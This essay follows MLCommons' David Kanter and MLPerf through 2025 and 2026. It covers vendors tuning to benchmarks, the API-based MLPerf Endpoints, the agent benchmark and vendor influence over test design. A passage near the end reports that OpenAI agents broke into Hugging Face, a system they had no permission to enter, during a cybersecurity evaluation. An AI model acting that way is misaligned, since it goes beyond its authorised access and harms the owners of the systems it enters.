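A similar worry remains, because a company can tune its hardware and software to the test. In the September 2025 inference round, 24 of the 27 entrants ran Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, so engineers had good reason to make that model fast. Better software alone had made NVIDIA's H100 chip 1.5 times faster at running it in the year to April 2025. Customers with a similar model will get much of that gain, but those with a very different one can't learn from MLPerf how much they will get. Kanter's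 remedy is to choose tests that resemble what companies run, so that tuning for the test helps customers too.

His answer didn't apply to the test the delegate had asked about, and he didn't claim it did. It doesn't apply to AILuminate either, because there the model's answers are the result. AILuminate relies on secret prompts instead.

When someone asked how MLPerf and AILuminate differed, Kanter said that MLPerf measures performance and efficiency, while AILuminate measures "risk and responsibility", or whether a model is doing what its owner intended. His example was a chatbot that goes off task and starts recommending cars.

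This is a poor description of AILuminate, which had come out the month before and doesn't penalise a chatbot for going off topic. A chatbot built to write racist abuse would also fail AILuminate, even though it was doing what its maker intended. Kanter was answering off the cuff about a project he no longer ran, so the slip may mean little. But the example is close to the one he gave Brave in 2024, which suggests that he still thought of AI safety largely as making products reliable.

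### Retiring old tests

Kanter said MLPerf has to retire tests often. The first training round had two translation tests. One used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, and the other used a transformer, which processes the words together. Companies mostly used recurrent networks at the time, but transformers looked promising, so MLPerf included both. Transformers turned out to be so much better that everyone switched, and MLPerf dropped the recurrent network test.

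Kanter wanted new tests to be slightly ahead of common practice, more so for training than for inference, since inference tests cover what companies already run. He gave the GPT-3 test as an example of following a new model "very, very quickly". That description is generous, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and MLPerf didn't add it until 2023. Part of the delay comes from MLPerf's openness, because competitors have to agree on every detail of a test before anyone can run it.

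MLPerf updated its tests faster in 2025. The training tests replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than twice as large and handles four times as much text at once. In September the inference tests added their first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The company DeepSeek had interrupted Kanter's talk in January, and MLPerf had a test for its model within eight months.

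Kanter presented that round in a five-minute keynote at the AI Infra Summit on 9 September. In a statement published that day in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), he called AI "a moving target" and said that buyers had more choices than ever. The round had a record number of entrants, but three of the five new processors came from NVIDIA.

Kanter made his boldest claim of the year when the April results came out, saying in an MLCommons (2025) press release that "the performance benchmarking feedback loop is working". In one year, the best result on Llama 2 70B had become 3.3 times faster and the median result twice as fast. If software made existing chips about 1.5 times faster, as it did for the H100, newer chips and larger systems accounted for the remaining factor of about 2.2. Chip makers were competing for billions of dollars in sales and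 would have improved their products without MLPerf. As in the early training rounds, the benchmark is more likely to have contributed to the software gain than to the rest, because engineers were tuning for a published test and could read each other's methods.

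## Testing AI services and agents, and the future of MLCommons, 2026

By 2026 Kanter thought MLPerf had become too slow. New AI models were appearing almost every fortnight, according to Tech Field Day's summary of a presentation it published in May, while MLPerf's inference results came out every six months. He made much the same point to theCUBE, a technology interview show, in about the first week of August. (The interview has no date, but Kanter said version 0.7 of his new benchmark had come out the week before, and CoreWeave dates that release to 28 July.)

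If both figures are right, about 13 models appear between rounds. Buyers don't need a new speed test for each of them, because models of similar size and design tend to run at similar speeds. Improvements in software are a better reason to test more often. Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), based on an interview with Kanter, cites an analyst who found that NVIDIA's GB300 systems became 2.77 times faster per chip on one reasoning test in six months, almost entirely through better software. A buyer who relied on the older result would have underestimated the systems' speed on that test by almost two thirds. Kanter told theCUBE that hardware people had started MLPerf, and that it now had to move at the speed of software.

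### How MLPerf Endpoints works

His solution was MLPerf Endpoints, which tests an AI service through its API, the interface that other programs use. In a public message in February, *MLPerf Endpoints Session at GTC on March 19th at noon*, Kanter (2026) promised a benchmark that would be "radically easier to use". MLCommons released a demonstration version at the March session, with results from AMD, Google, Intel, NVIDIA and a smaller company, Krai.

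In the older inference tests, the program that generated the requests ran on the same system as the model, and entrants had to make the two work together. MLCommons (2026) separated them. The entrant now gives the test program a web address, and the program sends its requests there in a standard format. The system under test can be a company's own server, a rented one, or a commercial service whose hardware the customer never sees.

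The program starts with a few simultaneous users and then raises the number. At each level it records how long users wait for the first token (word fragment), how long the whole response takes, how many tokens per second each user gets, and the throughput, which is the total tokens per second for all users. Entrants may adjust their settings for each level. As the load grows, throughput rises until the system reaches capacity, while each user's answers slow down.

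Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Two systems cost the same and run the same model:

| Simultaneous users | System | Wait for first token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 0.5 seconds | 60 | 6,000 |
| 100 | B | 2 seconds | 35 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | A | 4 seconds | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | B | 5 seconds | 25 | 25,000 |

Suppose a shop expects 100 customers at a time to use its support chatbot. System A starts answering in half a second and finishes a 300-token answer in 5.5 seconds. System B takes 10.6 seconds to finish an answer of the same length, so A is the better choice. An insurer that wants to summarise a million claims overnight, at 900 tokens each, should choose B. Nobody is waiting for each summary, so the insurer can send 1,000 requests at a time. B finishes the job in about 10 hours and A in about 25.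 If each vendor had published only its highest throughput, B would have looked better for both jobs.

MLCommons plots the measurements as a curve so buyers can find the part that matches their use. Kanter told Nutanix that entrants must supply at least seven points, which the chart joins with steps rather than a smooth line. A smooth line would show speeds that nobody had measured, and he said it could misrepresent performance by 20% to 30%.

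CoreWeave's result in July came from the high-load end of such a curve. Its system handled 16,384 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-R1 and produced 441,740 tokens per second, or about 27 for each request. It started 95% of answers within 5.77 seconds. That delay would be fine for overnight work but rather slow for a customer waiting in a chat window.

A drawback of testing through an API is that an outsider can see less of what is behind it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* promises that third parties can reproduce every result. This is easier to believe for a server, which a competitor could buy and set up the same way, than for a commercial service, which its owner can change overnight.

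### What buyers need

Kanter told theCUBE that benchmarks should be current, comparable, comprehensive and contextualized. He meant that results should keep up with new software, compare products in sensible economic terms, cover all the options a buyer would consider, and make sense to people who don't run data centres.

MLPerf Endpoints has made good progress on the first aim, and its charts are easier to read than the old spreadsheets. It has done less well on economic terms, because the results still don't include the full cost of running a system. When an audience member pressed Kanter on this at the March session, he said that the cost depends on things like the data centre's location and the local price of electricity, and that MLCommons was asking the industry how to represent it. This makes the full cost hard to report, but MLCommons could still publish the price of the hardware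 next to its speed.

The first two aims also conflict. A test has to change to stay current, and each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Someone buying a machine this month needs the new test, but measuring how much faster machines have become since last year requires the old one.

Kanter also told theCUBE that inference is "a lot like salt in cooking", because nobody eats salt on its own but a little improves almost everything. Companies used to keep AI on separate machines with separate staff, and he now saw them adding it to ordinary software, such as a bank's existing procedures. He expected almost every business program to have an agent eventually, and thought MLPerf might need dozens of tests to cover them all.

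Speed is harder to define for an agent because its work runs partly on AI chips and partly on ordinary computers. Kanter gave the example of looking for the best South Indian restaurant in Manhattan. One system might list ten restaurants and read the reviews for all of them, while a more accurate one could stop at three. Either could find a good restaurant, and he said it was "really tricky" to say which approach was right.

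### The agent benchmark

Kanter promised theCUBE an agent benchmark later in the year, covering software development, question answering and customer support. The first results came out in November as part of MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, according to NVIDIA (2026), and covered coding and business workflows. MLCommons had released the test itself in July. (It also added a test of a coding agent on a small local machine to September's ordinary inference round, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).)

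*Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes the benchmark's more than 900 jobs, which total over 30,000 steps. The coding jobs resemble those in SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs that came up in Kanter's 2025 talk. Workato, which sells software for automating office work, built the business jobs from realistic procedures and simulated customer data.

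An agent's job loads a machine differently from a single question because each step depends on everything before it. NVIDIA looked at 230 of the longer jobs and found that the typical amount of text grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A system that processed all of that text again at every step would mostly repeat earlier computation, so a good one stores its results and reuses them. The business jobs are usually shorter, but they begin with the same long list of rules and tools, which an efficient system can process once and reuse across thousands of conversations.

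The benchmark measures how quickly a system runs the model and checks that speed doesn't reduce quality. During the timed run, it compares the model's requests to use tools with reference values. A separate run on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test, measures whether the model can still complete whole tasks. Xu says the benchmark has three levels of accuracy checks, so an entrant can't win by cutting answers short.

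In the Tech Field Day presentation, Kanter said that judging the quality of agents' work was a complex problem and a long-term project for MLPerf. The November benchmark mostly avoids this problem. When two systems run the same model, the organisers only have to check that neither has made it worse, which is much easier than deciding whether an agent did a job well. Using the same model also largely answers the objection that developers may have trained their models on SWE-bench, because any advantage from that training would apply to both systems. But the benchmark won't help a company decide which agent to trust with its customers.

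NVIDIA's main claim from the November results was that its new Vera Rubin system produced over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 when each user had to get at least 50 tokens per second. The figures it published for the Kimi K3 model support this:

| System | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Power | Tokens per second per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
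| GB300 | 48 | 56.2 | 2,210 | 60 kW | 37 |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 50.4 | 41,414 | 101 kW | 410 |

That is an 11-fold difference, but it depends partly on which points the entrants measured. The GB300 was running comfortably above the 50-token limit. It might have been able to serve more users and still meet the limit, which would have raised its total and narrowed the gap. The steps on the chart prevent vendors from claiming speeds they never reached, but they can also make a system with few measurements near the limit look worse than it is.

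The Vera Rubin results were also provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified them, as NVIDIA said in a footnote. A companion article for a wider audience, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), gave the tenfold gain as one of the main results.

### Risk and the Hugging Face attack

John Furrier, theCUBE's host, told Kanter that safety had become the main topic of conversation in AI and that nobody really knew what it meant. Kanter replied that any measurement, whether of performance or risk, needs a written account of its purpose and precision. He then discussed MLPerf Endpoints.

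It's a good rule, but hard for safety tests to meet. AILuminate has a detailed written aim, but its margin of error can span more than one grade. A buyer who sees only the grade doesn't learn how precise it is.

Later Furrier brought up Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said a "testbed went off the rails again". He was apparently referring to an incident that July in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. Kanter answered, "That's right." He then said that one of the core insights in MLPerf was that "it's not just about speed", but "about how fast you get to the right answer", and moved on to the restaurants. (The transcript mislabels some of the speakers, but this reply is clearly his.)

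His reply doesn't address what went wrong at Hugging Face, where the agents attacked a computer system they had no permission to enter. An agent can do that and still produce a correct answer. Furrier's remark was brief and vague, and he didn't ask a question, so it would be unfair to treat Kanter's reply as his considered view of the incident. But the reply suggests that Kanter was thinking about agents mainly in terms of speed and accuracy. MLPerf's agent benchmark couldn't have detected such an attack, since it tests how well a machine runs a model on prepared jobs. MLCommons lists its work on agent safety separately, under AILuminate.

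### Slow consensus and who pays for it

Furrier suggested that MLCommons had outgrown its name and could call itself AI Commons. Kanter joked about asking him to help rename it, but he described an organisation with a fairly narrow scope. The Linux Foundation, a much larger nonprofit, hosts a huge number of open source projects, but when people ask Kanter whether MLCommons would host theirs, as they often do, he sends them elsewhere. He wants MLCommons to take on work that is relevant to AI and needs its expertise in measurement or data.

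The members who fund MLCommons also make its decisions by consensus. Kanter said that consensus builds trust but is slow, and admitted that the slowness was awkward when "everything's moving at a million miles an hour".

MLPerf Endpoints avoids part of this problem by letting entrants submit results at any time instead of waiting for the next round. MLCommons says it will keep peer review and audits. This speeds up only the results, because members still have to agree on each new test, and others can move faster. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reported results from a rival benchmark for coding agents on 12 June, five months before MLPerf's. At the pace Kanter described, about ten new models would have come out in between.

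The members are getting faster, though, as they showed with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The agent benchmark used the Kimi K2.6 model in July and had moved to Kimi K3 by November, a four-month turnaround that is slow only by the AI industry's standards.

The more serious objection is that the companies under test pay for the tests and help design them. According to Xu, employees of NVIDIA and Intel chaired the group that built the agent benchmark, and AMD's engineers made leading contributions. Kanter said on AMD's website that the company had helped build MLPerf Endpoints "from day one". MLCommons launched it at GTC, NVIDIA's conference. Kanter told theCUBE that a member will sometimes call a plan 90% right and ask for a small change so that its own products can take part. He presented this as a way to make the benchmarks broader, and often it probably is, but a company trying to tilt a test in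 its favour would make the same kind of request.

Rivalry between the members guards against that, but less well where all the vendors want the same thing. For example, none of them gains much from a chart that shows prices next to speeds, and MLPerf still doesn't have one. The reasons Kanter gave may fully explain this, but buyers would have more reason than vendors to solve the problem. MLCommons has invited buyers to join an advisory council, and working out how to include prices would be a good first job for it.

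Rivalry between companies also doesn't control how they advertise their results. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reported that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places after the April 2026 inference round, using different models and set-ups.

Still, a benchmark from outside MLCommons isn't necessarily more independent. Artificial Analysis developed its agent test with NVIDIA, according to Forkast, and NVIDIA's chips led the first results. A test that several competitors have argued over is probably fairer than one that a single vendor helped make.

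Kanter's best evidence that buyers trust the process is an anecdote. He told Nutanix, which helped develop MLPerf Endpoints, that an executive at a large American bank had said "no vendor steps in my door without having MLPerf numbers". A bank about to spend millions on machines it will keep for years can reasonably wait a few months for results that competing vendors have checked. Waiting makes less sense for a company renting an AI service by the month, and MLPerf Endpoints is meant for those customers too.
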